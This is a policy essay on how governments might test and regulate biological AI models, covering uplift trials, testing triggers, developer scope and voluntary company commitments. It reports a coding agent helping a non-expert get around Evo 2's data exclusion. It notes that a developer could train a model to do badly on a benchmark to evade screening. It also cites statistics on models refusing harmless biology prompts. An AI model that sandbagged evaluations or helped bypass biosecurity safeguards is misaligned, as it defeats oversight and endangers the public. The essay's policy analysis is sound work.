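Two trials published since then judged written plans rather than laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Experts had identified 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model offers novices material uplift.

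That conclusion still seems too strong. Comparing two models can show whether one helps more than the other, but showing that neither helps requires a control group without a model. A small sample with an outlier is also weak evidence that there is no effect. Reflection acknowledges that the trial didn't capture laboratory skill or troubleshooting, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

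The other trial, by Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights, is more useful to someone writing a rule. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue that researchers should define the participants, the threat, the baseline and what counts as "material" uplift before they start. Otherwise nobody can compare one company's study with another's. GovAI made much the same complaint about evaluations in the EU.

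Gupta and colleagues divided their participants into three groups. One planned with only public tools, one planned with the model, and one planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. This design let the researchers measure help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing one, two kinds of uplift that other studies combine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones.

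A model can give expert-level instructions without making people much better at planning, perhaps because they could have found similar instructions elsewhere. A law that limits the quality of a model's answers could therefore block a model that a law limiting uplift would allow.

The studies also define "novice" differently. The biological part of the Amazon trial accepted only people who had completed at least one relevant college course but did not have a biology degree. The Boston-area trial by Hong and colleagues admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in certain techniques, and 18% of its participants came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. A history student who had never studied biology could join that trial but not Amazon's. If a law required only that participants be novices, a developer could choose the definition that gave the lower result.

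The choice of task makes an even bigger difference. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with a chatbot were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as novices with only the internet. The estimate for work at the laboratory bench was 1.42, so a regulator applying a twofold limit could reach either verdict by choosing the test. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the tasks differ so much. They also report that another group thinks the barrier of laboratory skill is overstated. If that group is right, the computer results are a better guide to the danger than they seem.

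It isn't clear that any of these designs would suit a protein or genome model. A novice would struggle to use such a model, so a trial with novices might show no uplift even if the model greatly helped a trained biologist. A suitable trial would recruit people with the skills to use the model and give them a harmless design task.

### Which capabilities to test for

Testers also need to know which capabilities to test for. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on a 2024 US policy on risky biological research, which lists the outcomes that should lead to a review of an experiment. For each outcome, the paper describes what a model would need to be able to do to help someone reach it. The table gives the outcomes in simplified form.

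| What a model could help someone do | With a pathogen or toxin in general | With a pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Make it spread more easily | Listed | Listed |
| Make it cause more severe disease | Listed | Listed |
| Help it escape existing immunity | Listed | Listed |
| Make it resist drugs or other treatment | Listed | |
| Make a toxin stronger or design a new one | Listed | |
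| Make it last longer or disperse more easily | Listed | |
| Change which hosts or tissues it affects | Listed | |
| Make it harder to detect | Listed | |
| Make a population more susceptible | Listed | |
| Recreate, acquire or transfer it | | Listed |

Pannu and colleagues would test for the capabilities in the right-hand column first. A toxin can kill many people, but it can't keep spreading after the original attack as a contagious virus can. They acknowledge that ordinary laboratory safety puts more weight on smaller, more common accidents, but argue that evaluators with limited resources should start with the worst outcomes.

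The paper also proposes testing for capabilities rather than named pathogens. A list of pathogens is easy to follow and works well for controlling access to the organisms themselves, but a developer could pass a test on every listed virus with a model that made an unlisted one more contagious. However, a general capability such as "make it spread more easily" is much harder to test than a question about a particular virus, and the paper leaves others to work out how to turn such a capability into an actual test.

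When Pannu and colleagues published the list in May 2025, they knew of no published outside assessment of misuse risk from a model trained on biological sequences or structures. By then, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the list's examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. BioRiskEval appeared five months later and covers part of the list, mainly predicting virulence and the effects of mutations.

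They prefer computer tasks with measurable answers to tests that depend heavily on human judgement, because other people can repeat them. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that shows how much work human judgement takes, even for a chatbot. The researchers put 1,010 questions to an open-source model, and a few of the answers were useless because the model had misread the name of a bacterium. Fifteen experts each rated between 200 and 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. Three had to change grading software partway through.

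A regulator could improve consistency by giving each answer to several experts and checking how often they agree. But few people are qualified to do this, and a law that covered many models would take a lot of their time.

Ackerman and colleagues also question whether tests that use harmless substitutes are accurate. There is less public information about how to work with notorious weapons in a laboratory than there is for ordinary bacteria, and more about their history as weapons, so a chatbot may be better or worse on them than a substitute would suggest. Pannu and colleagues accept that a good substitute has to measure the dangerous ability accurately as well as avoid accidents. The Evo phages meet the safety requirement much better than the accuracy requirement.

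Finally, Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to agree before testing on limits and on what happens when a model exceeds them. Possible responses include removing dangerous knowledge, restricting access and having the government review risks and benefits. They don't propose numerical limits, so a regulator who adopted their list today would know what to look for but not how much of it to allow.

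### Assessing the literature instead

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, doubts that governments should start by testing models. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by its researchers Smith, Rose and colleagues, advises the UK government to first assess the risks using published research and conversations with experts. Halstead similarly suggests that governments search the literature for worrying capabilities.

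Their main argument is that biological tools are too varied for a common test. A test of whether a protein model can design a toxin can't be used on a tool that assembles genomes, and each kind of tool takes different expertise to operate. A government would need dozens of tests and many specialists to cover them all.

A testing mandate couldn't easily single out the riskiest biological tools. The best chatbots come from a few large companies and take enormous compute to train, but leading biological tools come from many universities and companies, and some take fairly little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took only about 3×10²¹ FLOP to train. Smith and colleagues add that nobody knows which step in making a biological weapon most often stops people, so nobody knows which tools would help an attacker most. They also warn that tests can create risks.

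A literature assessment is cheaper and can cover many more tools. Chan and colleagues describe a survey that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. The survey required no dangerous experiments, and it found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how hard it was to obtain.

However, assessors who review the literature can only use published results. In the summer of 2025, they would have found the Evo 2 developers' report that leaving human viruses out of the training data had weakened the model's performance on those viruses, and they would probably have been reassured by it. Wei and colleagues had to test the model to learn that the protection was weaker than it looked, and later reviews could include their result only because they had done so.

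Assessments involve judgement too, and a developer could challenge them for that reason. For example, the researchers who rated ESM3's contribution to an attack called their ratings subjective. Two panels given the same file might rate a model differently. A government could find out how often this happens by having several panels rate the same file, which would cost much less than repeating a laboratory trial.

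Smith and colleagues would still use assessments to find high-risk kinds of tool. Where the literature wasn't enough to decide, they would have experts red-team some of those tools, and the results could help someone write automated tests for later models. Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to concentrate on the worst risks, so the two groups mostly disagree about what should happen before the release of a kind of model that nobody has yet assessed. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes another option, reviewing a model's risks and benefits before the model is finished.

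This order makes sense for biological tools in general, since most probably need no test. It works less well for a large new genome model with open weights, because people will have downloaded the model by the time a literature on it develops. A regulator could handle such models separately and require a direct test of any that belong to a kind already assessed as high-risk.

### What would settle the matter

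The most useful next experiment would check whether a model's scores on computer-based tests predict how well its designs work in a laboratory. Researchers could score a range of genome models on tests like BioRiskEval's, have each model design several kinds of harmless virus, and see whether the models with better scores produce more designs that work. If they don't, a regulator would have no good reason to block a model because of its score. If they do, the regulator would have some evidence for using the scores, but would still have to extrapolate from harmless viruses to dangerous ones.

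Repeatability is easier to check. A body such as CAISI could send the same few models to several laboratories, without telling them which developers had excluded dangerous data, and compare the verdicts. Each laboratory would test the models as released, then modify them on the same fixed budget and test them again. If the laboratories agreed on the released copies but not on the modified ones, a law could reasonably start by enforcing tests of the released copies and require only a report on the modified ones.

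An uplift trial for biological models would recruit trained biologists and give half of them a design model. The task should be harmless, and perhaps a third of people should be able to do it without help, because a trial in which almost everyone fails can't measure the model's effect precisely. A small pilot would show whether the difficulty was right before anyone paid for the full trial.

Legislators could decide now, before they know which developers would benefit, how much uplift is too much and who should bear the risk when the uncertainty range around a test result includes that limit. More data won't answer either question. Legislators could also require developers to run specified tests and report the results, since a regulator can check whether a developer did so even if nobody agrees on a pass mark. A ban based on a score is harder to justify until laboratories have shown that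 they get similar scores for the same model and that those scores predict what the model can do outside the test.

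## Which models and developers a rule could reach

Even a reliable test would prevent little harm if the law required it for the wrong models. People who agree on how to test a genome model and what result should stop its release could still disagree about whether a doctoral student who has adapted a small protein model for her thesis should face the same requirement.

Deciding which models a rule should cover is harder for biological models than for chatbots, because universities and companies of every size build them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to what is now CAISI, estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of biological models are publicly available. In the centre's preliminary analysis, most had open weights, and the vast majority of developers neither discussed misuse nor did anything to prevent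 it. The centre also notes that the most dangerous model might not be among the largest. A law that covered every biological model would therefore mostly burden harmless research, while one that copied the size thresholds used for chatbots could miss the models legislators meant to cover.

### Four possible triggers

The centre recommended extra scrutiny for a biological model that meets any of three conditions: its developer claims it has a dangerous capability, its training data was highly sensitive, or its training compute exceeded 10²³ FLOP. A legislature could add a high test score as a fourth condition.

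"Scrutiny" here can mean a review of documents as well as a test. That may be why the compute figure is a thousand times lower than the one several of the centre's researchers had proposed for compulsory evaluation in *Science* a few months earlier.

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's size and the amount of data. Very large models are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Biology models trends* acknowledges gaps in its data but says it is unlikely to have missed models far above the trend, since expensive models tend to attract attention.

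Compute may be a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. Halstead expects it to predict risk less reliably for biological tools than for chatbots, because biological tools differ so much from one another. According to the forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, biological models seem to improve only modestly or inconsistently with scale, and experts suspect that data limits them more than compute does.

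Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. In 2024 Halstead knew of three models above 10²³ FLOP. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that the compute used for leading biological models grows two- to fourfold a year. If that rate continued from Evo 2's release in February 2025, the leading models would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP between late 2027 and late 2030. But Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that scaling was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably.

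A developer could avoid a compute threshold by stopping just below it, or by adapting someone else's trained model and counting only the compute they added. If the law also counted the compute used to train the original model, every student who adapted Evo 2 for a harmless purpose would exceed the threshold.

The data trigger would cover far fewer people. The centre calls biological data highly sensitive if it meets two conditions. It must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that someone could modify to cause one. It must also reveal something useful for misuse, such as what makes the pathogen spread, cause severe disease or escape immunity. Asking developers whether they used such data is easy, but checking their answers is harder. The centre wanted the government to develop tools that could detect sensitive data in a training set. Until such tools work, a dishonest developer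 could leave a dataset out of their description.

This trigger is also based on the assumption that dangerous abilities come from dangerous data, and the evidence for that is mixed. ESM3's developers found that a version trained without worrying viral proteins was worse than one trained on them at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins didn't suffer unduly. But the centre also cites a study of OpenFold, which predicts protein structures, where removing broad categories of protein shapes from the training data made very little difference to how well the model predicted them. The centre concedes that its definition may be too narrow.

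Ordinary data is also plentiful. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that the main databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, roughly ten times as many as the leading models had used when the paper was written. If a very large model could learn dangerous skills from those sequences, only the compute trigger or a test would identify the model.

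A trigger based on developers' claims works because scientists often build a model to do what a regulator would worry about. A group that wants to design vaccines ahead of an outbreak will report that its model predicts how a virus could escape immunity, so a regulator can learn of the ability by reading the paper. This approach misses abilities that nobody looked for, including those that few developers would think to measure, such as designing sequences that evade DNA screening.

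A developer can avoid a trigger based on its published claims by reporting less. A company may lose little by doing so, but an academic group that hides its best result will struggle to publish. The trigger could therefore penalise the most open groups. A claim that first appears in a paper published alongside the weights also comes too late to require a test before release, so developers would have to declare such results in advance.

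Measured capability is the trigger closest to what legislators care about, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires a test. The centre proposes a first screen to address this. Developers of protein and genome models already run benchmarks to show how good their models are. ESM3's developers, for example, used part of ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Other developers could run ProteinGym's viral part and report the score. This would cost much less than having experts red-team every model, which the centre considered infeasible.

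The screen detects only the ability it measures, so a regulator could not use it to assess a tool that plans experiments. A developer could also evade the screen by submitting an early version of the model, or by training the final version to do badly on a well-known benchmark.

### ESM3, Evo 2 and a small model

The triggers give very different results for real models. Evo 2 used about 2.25×10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and the largest ESM3 about 1.07×10²⁴, according to published estimates. The smallest ESM3, whose weights anyone can download, probably used about 6.5×10²¹.

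For comparison, suppose a university group further trains a public protein model on 50 million tokens of new laboratory data that meets the centre's definition of highly sensitive. The model has 650 million parameters, and someone else had trained it on 100 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the original training took about 3.9×10²⁰ FLOP and the group added about 2×10¹⁷.

| Model | Compute above 10²³ FLOP | Highly sensitive data | Developer claims a dangerous capability | High score on a virus benchmark |
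|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ESM3 | Yes, about 11 times above | Probably not | No | Unclear |
| Open ESM3 | No, about 15 times below | No | No | Probably not, as released |
| Evo 2 | Yes, about 22 times above | No | No | Probably not, as released |
| Small adapted model | No, about 250 times below | Yes | Only if the group reports it | Probably, if the benchmark covers the right ability |

Some of these entries are judgements. The largest ESM3 model probably doesn't use highly sensitive data, because viral protein sequences alone would not meet the centre's definition. No agency has set a limit for the last column.

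The compute trigger covers the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 but misses the university group's small model, which may be more worrying than Evo 2 even though it used less than a ten-millionth of the compute. The data trigger covers the small model but misses the other two. The open version of ESM3 meets none of the conditions, which is the right outcome only if filtering its training data removed the dangerous abilities and nobody restores them.

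Combining the triggers helps, but the result depends on how many a model must meet before the law applies. A law that required only one would cover every model in the table except the open ESM3, which would be reasonable if the duty were to fill in a form. Requiring two would probably limit the law to the small model, which would be reasonable if developers had to pay for months of testing.

### How many models might need a closer look

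The best estimate comes from the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, the survey of 57 advanced tools that Chan and colleagues describe. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced it. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains how the researchers went about it. They defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then found 1,131 tools through a literature search, suggestions from experts and a further targeted search. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.)

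The researchers judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities. They chose 57 of them to cover a range of tasks, technical designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They assessed what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, and combined the results into a single score.

| Class | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
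| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the red tools could perform tasks such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 most worrying tools (61.5%) were fully open-source. A new duty to test before release would come too late for those eight, but it could apply to their successors.

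If the same share of all 367 shortlisted tools were rated red, a regulator would have about 84 to examine. That figure is rough because the researchers didn't choose the 57 tools at random, but it suggests that a well-targeted rule might require dozens of tests rather than thousands. The list would need constant updating, since most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

A high rating doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, and Zakaria recommends evaluating and red-teaming the priority tools in greater depth. The index would also be awkward to use as a legal list, because the public version doesn't name the 57 tools. *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* interprets the omission as deliberate, to avoid advertising the tools to attackers. But developers need to know whether a law applies to them, so a regulator that relied on a confidential list would have to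 privately notify the developer of each tool on it.

RAND is building a successor that will track new tools. It would publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. Developers would get a calculator that estimates a model's risk from its features and planned release. RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate, which is sensible because the developer supplies all the inputs.

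Public databases of AI models are incomplete, so a regulator who relies on one could miss models that a rule should cover. The hackathon team behind the policy dashboard found three later versions of RFdiffusion, a protein design tool, in a specialised database, while a general database listed only the original.

### Language models that operate biological tools

A language model and a biological tool can each look acceptable in separate tests and still be dangerous together. Using a protein model well can require programming and biology skills. A language model may be worse than a protein model at designing proteins, but it can choose a suitable tool, write the code to run it and explain the output. Testing the language model without tools would miss what it could do with a good one, while testing the biological tool alone could overstate the skill an attacker needs.

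The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief describes two ways that combining language models with biological tools could add to the danger. People with little training might use tools that now require an expert, and experts might get further than before because an agent could connect several tools and improve a design over many rounds. The Forum wants developers to evaluate the two together, including whether an agent could rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked for combined testing in 2024, citing an evaluation in which GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions for using Rosetta, a protein design program.

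Agents may also weaken the protections on biological models. GovAI found that a coding agent helped a non-expert get around Evo 2's data exclusion, but GovAI thinks the actual risk of misuse is most likely low because other public models already perform better.

Nobody could test every combination of language model and biological tool. Five language models and 1,131 tools make 5,655 pairs, and agents that use several tools at once would add more combinations. The Johns Hopkins centre recognised this problem and suggested research into which combinations could produce a dangerous capability. Testing the five language models only with the 13 tools in the index's highest class would reduce the number of pairs to 65.

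The law would also have to assign responsibility for those tests. The Forum writes that "no single entity can manage these intersectional risks independently", which is true but doesn't help a legislator who has to name someone. The Forum's members are also the companies a legislator would be most likely to name. The Forum accepts that some of them may be well placed to evaluate the combinations, and that they could log what their agents do with biological tools or require human approval for riskier work. But it says they can't monitor the wider ecosystem of biological tools.

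Suppose a university publishes the weights of a protein model in March and an AI company releases an agent in June that can operate it. The university could not have tested its model with an agent that didn't exist, so the company should test the pair. If the agent came first, the university could test them together, but it might lack the money or the necessary access to the agent. It would be simpler to make the company retest its agent regularly with a short list of worrying tools. The company can also act on a bad result by preventing its agent from using a tool, whereas the university can't recall the weights.

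This solution doesn't work once the language model's weights are also public, because the company no longer controls what the agent does. The company would have to test such a model with the listed tools before release, and nobody could do much about a dangerous tool that appeared afterwards.

### Universities

Exempting academic research could exclude many of the models that most need a test before release. Halstead writes that the vast majority of leading biological tools are open-source. An open model is equally dangerous whether a university or a company publishes it. An academic exemption would still be popular and easy to write, and revenue thresholds like California's already have much the same effect.

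The case for an exemption is mostly about money and expertise. The Johns Hopkins centre observes that academic developers often have few resources, may know little about biosecurity and may fear the stigma of a bad result. It proposes helping them comply. Government grants could set aside money for an outside evaluation, and evaluators could supply the tests and computing power. The centre also suggests guidance on choosing an evaluator, similar to NIST's existing advice to small businesses on choosing a cybersecurity supplier.

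The centre also proposes reviewing some models before anyone builds them. A funder and an expert committee would consider what a proposed model could reasonably be expected to do, and could ask for changes or decline to approve it. This would keep a group from working for years on a model it couldn't release. However, the committee would have to predict what the model could do without testing it, and might be wrong. The centre's template, a policy on dual-use research, covered only federally funded work, so a privately funded group could have avoided the review. The centre wants to extend it to private developers.

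### Developers abroad

Two counts, which used different methods, suggest that a US law would apply to most of the largest biological models but fewer than half of the specialised ones. Bloomfield and colleagues found that nearly all the biological models trained with the most compute had a US-based author. The hackathon team sorted 103 protein engineering models by the corresponding author's country and attributed 42 to American institutions.

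Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that the United States and China account for most of the models in its database. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover the majority of those models, but it would leave gaps, since the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries.

Halstead warns that developers might move to avoid regulation. A professor is unlikely to emigrate to avoid one evaluation, but an international team could easily let its foreign members publish the weights. A law could instead cover any model that people in the country helped to build, wherever the team releases it. It would still not cover teams with no local members. A legislature could also require large model-hosting sites to check whether covered models have been evaluated, which would affect foreign developers who want to use those sites. Developers could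 still post the weights elsewhere.

The Johns Hopkins centre would rather that national AI safety institutes agreed on which capabilities are dangerous and which test results should lead to safeguards. Developers would then gain less by moving to another country. The institutes would need their countries' legislatures to make the agreement binding.

### Modified copies

Someone who adapts an open model may have no connection with its original developer. The university group in the worked example added about 0.05% of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold in the EU's guidelines. Under such a rule, the group would not have to test its model, even if the new data made it far more dangerous.

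It makes more sense to base the duty to test on what someone added to a model than on how much computing they used. If a group trains an existing model on highly sensitive data and publishes the result, the duty should pass to that group. The data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose could define which data counts. The original developer would still have to test what others could do with the model on a modest, fixed budget, but would not have to test every later copy.

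A testing law can do little about someone who modifies a model in secret and never publishes the result. It can only make the publicly released model they start from less useful for that purpose, or make the data they need harder to get.

### What a workable scope would need

A law could require a short declaration first and reserve testing for the few models that seem to need it. Before releasing a biological model that met any of the triggers, the developer would report its training compute, training data, claimed capabilities and score on a standard screen. This might take an hour for a student with a harmless adaptation of Evo 2. Officials would then order a test if the model used highly sensitive data, scored well on the screen or met several triggers at once.

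The statute would have to let the regulator change the details. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted its compute threshold revisited regularly, because better chips and methods let developers get the same capability for less. The regulator would also need the power to apply the rule to a model that met none of the conditions but looked dangerous for another reason, and it would have to tell the developer promptly.

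Everyone who published a covered model would have the same duty, and those who couldn't pay would get public money. Companies that offer general-purpose agents would test them with the listed biological tools. Because the data and claims triggers depend on honest answers, the law would need to penalise false declarations, and the regulator would have to check some of the declarations. They would still miss a model whose danger nobody had recognised, though a later literature review might find it.

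## Whether voluntary commitments by AI developers hold

A testing law makes the most difference to developers who would otherwise skip the tests or ignore the results. The largest chatbot companies already test for biological misuse, but outsiders struggle to compare their results. Worrying results have led these companies to add safeguards, but there is no publicly known case of one delaying a release. Most makers of biological AI models appear not to test for misuse at all.

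### What the chatbot companies promise

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's biological tests in safety documents for major releases. Some companies also let governments test their models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes a November 2024 test by the US and UK governments, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on biological research questions but sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics tools.

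Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind go further and set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. The table combines *BioTIER*'s account of models from the past year with the definitions in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Position of a recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
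| Anthropic | Could help people with basic technical training pursue known weapons | Helps experts pursue new weapons ("CB-2") | Claude Opus 4.8 has safeguards for the lower threshold and is below the higher one |
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help to novices in making known threats | "Critical": helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats | GPT-5.5 is High |
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold that gives early warning | A "critical capability level": substantial help to attackers with limited resources in causing mass harm | Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level |

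Each company defines its own risk thresholds, chooses its own tests and decides whether its model has reached them, so a regulator could not tell from the companies' risk labels whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3 Pro would help an attacker more.

The thresholds have changed how developers released some models. In May 2025 evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic released it with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Google DeepMind also added precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro.

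Some safeguards make a product worse for paying customers. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's Fable hands most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects. A company concerned only with sales would probably not do this.

In all these cases the company still released the model. The safeguards may always have been ready in time, and outsiders can't tell what a company would have done if they hadn't been.

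Companies also judge their own compliance. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its policy in a few ways. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses voluntarily, but it was judging breaches of a rule that it had written and could relax.

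### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* consisted mainly of if-then promises. The May 2025 version let the company deploy a model if it was far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold with the required safeguards in place. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An April revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

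Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite, though it doesn't discuss the pause pledge by name. One is that biological tests had stopped producing clear results. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic had supported the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in the hope of better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

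Anthropic also says that governments have acted slowly and that the political climate has turned against regulation. Finally, it argues that no company could meet the policy's highest requirements alone. Its example is protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the highest safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

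The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but calls these goals "nonbinding".

Critics say AI developers repeatedly weaken their promises as they come due. The newsletter Transformer headlined its February report "The end of voluntary pauses". In 2025, Obsolete made a similar complaint about Anthropic, which had promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3 but released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having done so. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

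In May 2026 Anthropic also revised CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises the old wording as help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face, a model that greatly helped a good team without replacing its best scientist could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. The new definition may describe the danger better, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

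Anthropic's reasons for the February rewrite are believable, and two of them are also good arguments for a law. If one company can't take a costly precaution unless its competitors do, a rule that binds them all would help. The ambiguity of the tests doesn't support a law in the same way, because legislators would have the same trouble deciding when a model had crossed a line.

### How often models refuse

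SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark offers one of the few direct comparisons between companies. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from an ordinary user and answer the other 144, which are harmless but sometimes close to a dangerous subject. SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers.

Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and eight Claude models exceeded 90%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest rate, at 47.1%, while the company's closed GPT-5 refused 73.4%. Only 10 of the 398 prompts were consistently refused by every model, and almost all the models shared one blind spot, which SecureBio does not identify.

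This variation limits what any careful company can achieve alone, because someone refused by one model can often get an answer from another. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the capability lead of closed models over open ones at only about four months. Strict refusals in the best closed models therefore delay misuse at most briefly, unless open models also become safer.

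Cautious models refuse some harmless prompts, but this drawback seems limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless prompts that cautious models refused were close to being dangerous, so caution interfered less with general biology questions than that figure suggests.

Safeguards can also change without a new model release. SecureBio retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after first evaluating them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, with almost no effect on its answers to harmless questions. The refusal rate had fallen by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20, and had hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. Users and regulators could therefore no longer rely on the earlier scores for three of the four models.

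Companies can present their results in ways that are hard to compare, even when they use the same test. Reflection reports that its Beam model refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and ranked second among the 13 models Reflection evaluated. In SecureBio's comparison of 52 models, at least 16 scored higher than Beam's reported result. Reflection ran the test itself, so its scoring may differ slightly from SecureBio's, but the choice of competitors clearly affects the ranking more.

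A refusal rate measures how often a model declines direct questions. It doesn't show whether the model's answers are accurate or useful to an attacker, so a model that knows little biology could score badly and still pose little danger. SecureBio used single questions in English and didn't try to get around the safeguards, so a model with a high score could still fail against a determined adversary. Developers with access to the prompts could also train a model to do well on them, although SecureBio kept some back to detect this. The test doesn't apply to protein and genome models, since they can't refuse.

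SecureBio has financial ties to the industry whose models it tests. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though SecureBio says no funder influenced the prompts or the analysis. It also licenses tests to several leading developers. Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

### What makers of biological models do

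The main promise from makers of biological AI models is Responsible AI x Biodesign, a statement that protein designers published in March 2024. More than 90 scientists had signed it by then, and others joined later. The signatories promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. No authority enforces the statement, and there is no penalty for breaking it.

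A university can look at a laboratory's invoices to check whether it has kept a promise to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A promise to test a model is much harder to judge when nobody has agreed on what an adequate test is. A signatory could run a small check, keep the result private and reasonably believe that she had kept her word.

Few developers seem to have gone further, judging by the Johns Hopkins centre's 2024 analysis. The best-known exceptions are the makers of ESM3 and Evo 2, who removed worrying data before training, tested the effect and published the results.

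That openness let Wei and colleagues check Evo 2's data exclusion and find its weaknesses, though too late to affect the model's release.

Both groups of developers acted because they expected a problem, but neither had promised to withhold the weights if a later test went badly. The two groups also tested different things, so their results don't show which model is safer. Biohub has announced open weights only for the smallest ESM3 model, but a company can withhold its larger models for commercial as well as safety reasons.

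Outside testers have started to examine what happens when language models operate these tools. Mueller and Donoughe report that in ABLE, one of SecureBio's tests, agents could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent over a longer series of steps. This work helps the companies that make agents, but it doesn't require anything of the people who publish the protein models.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

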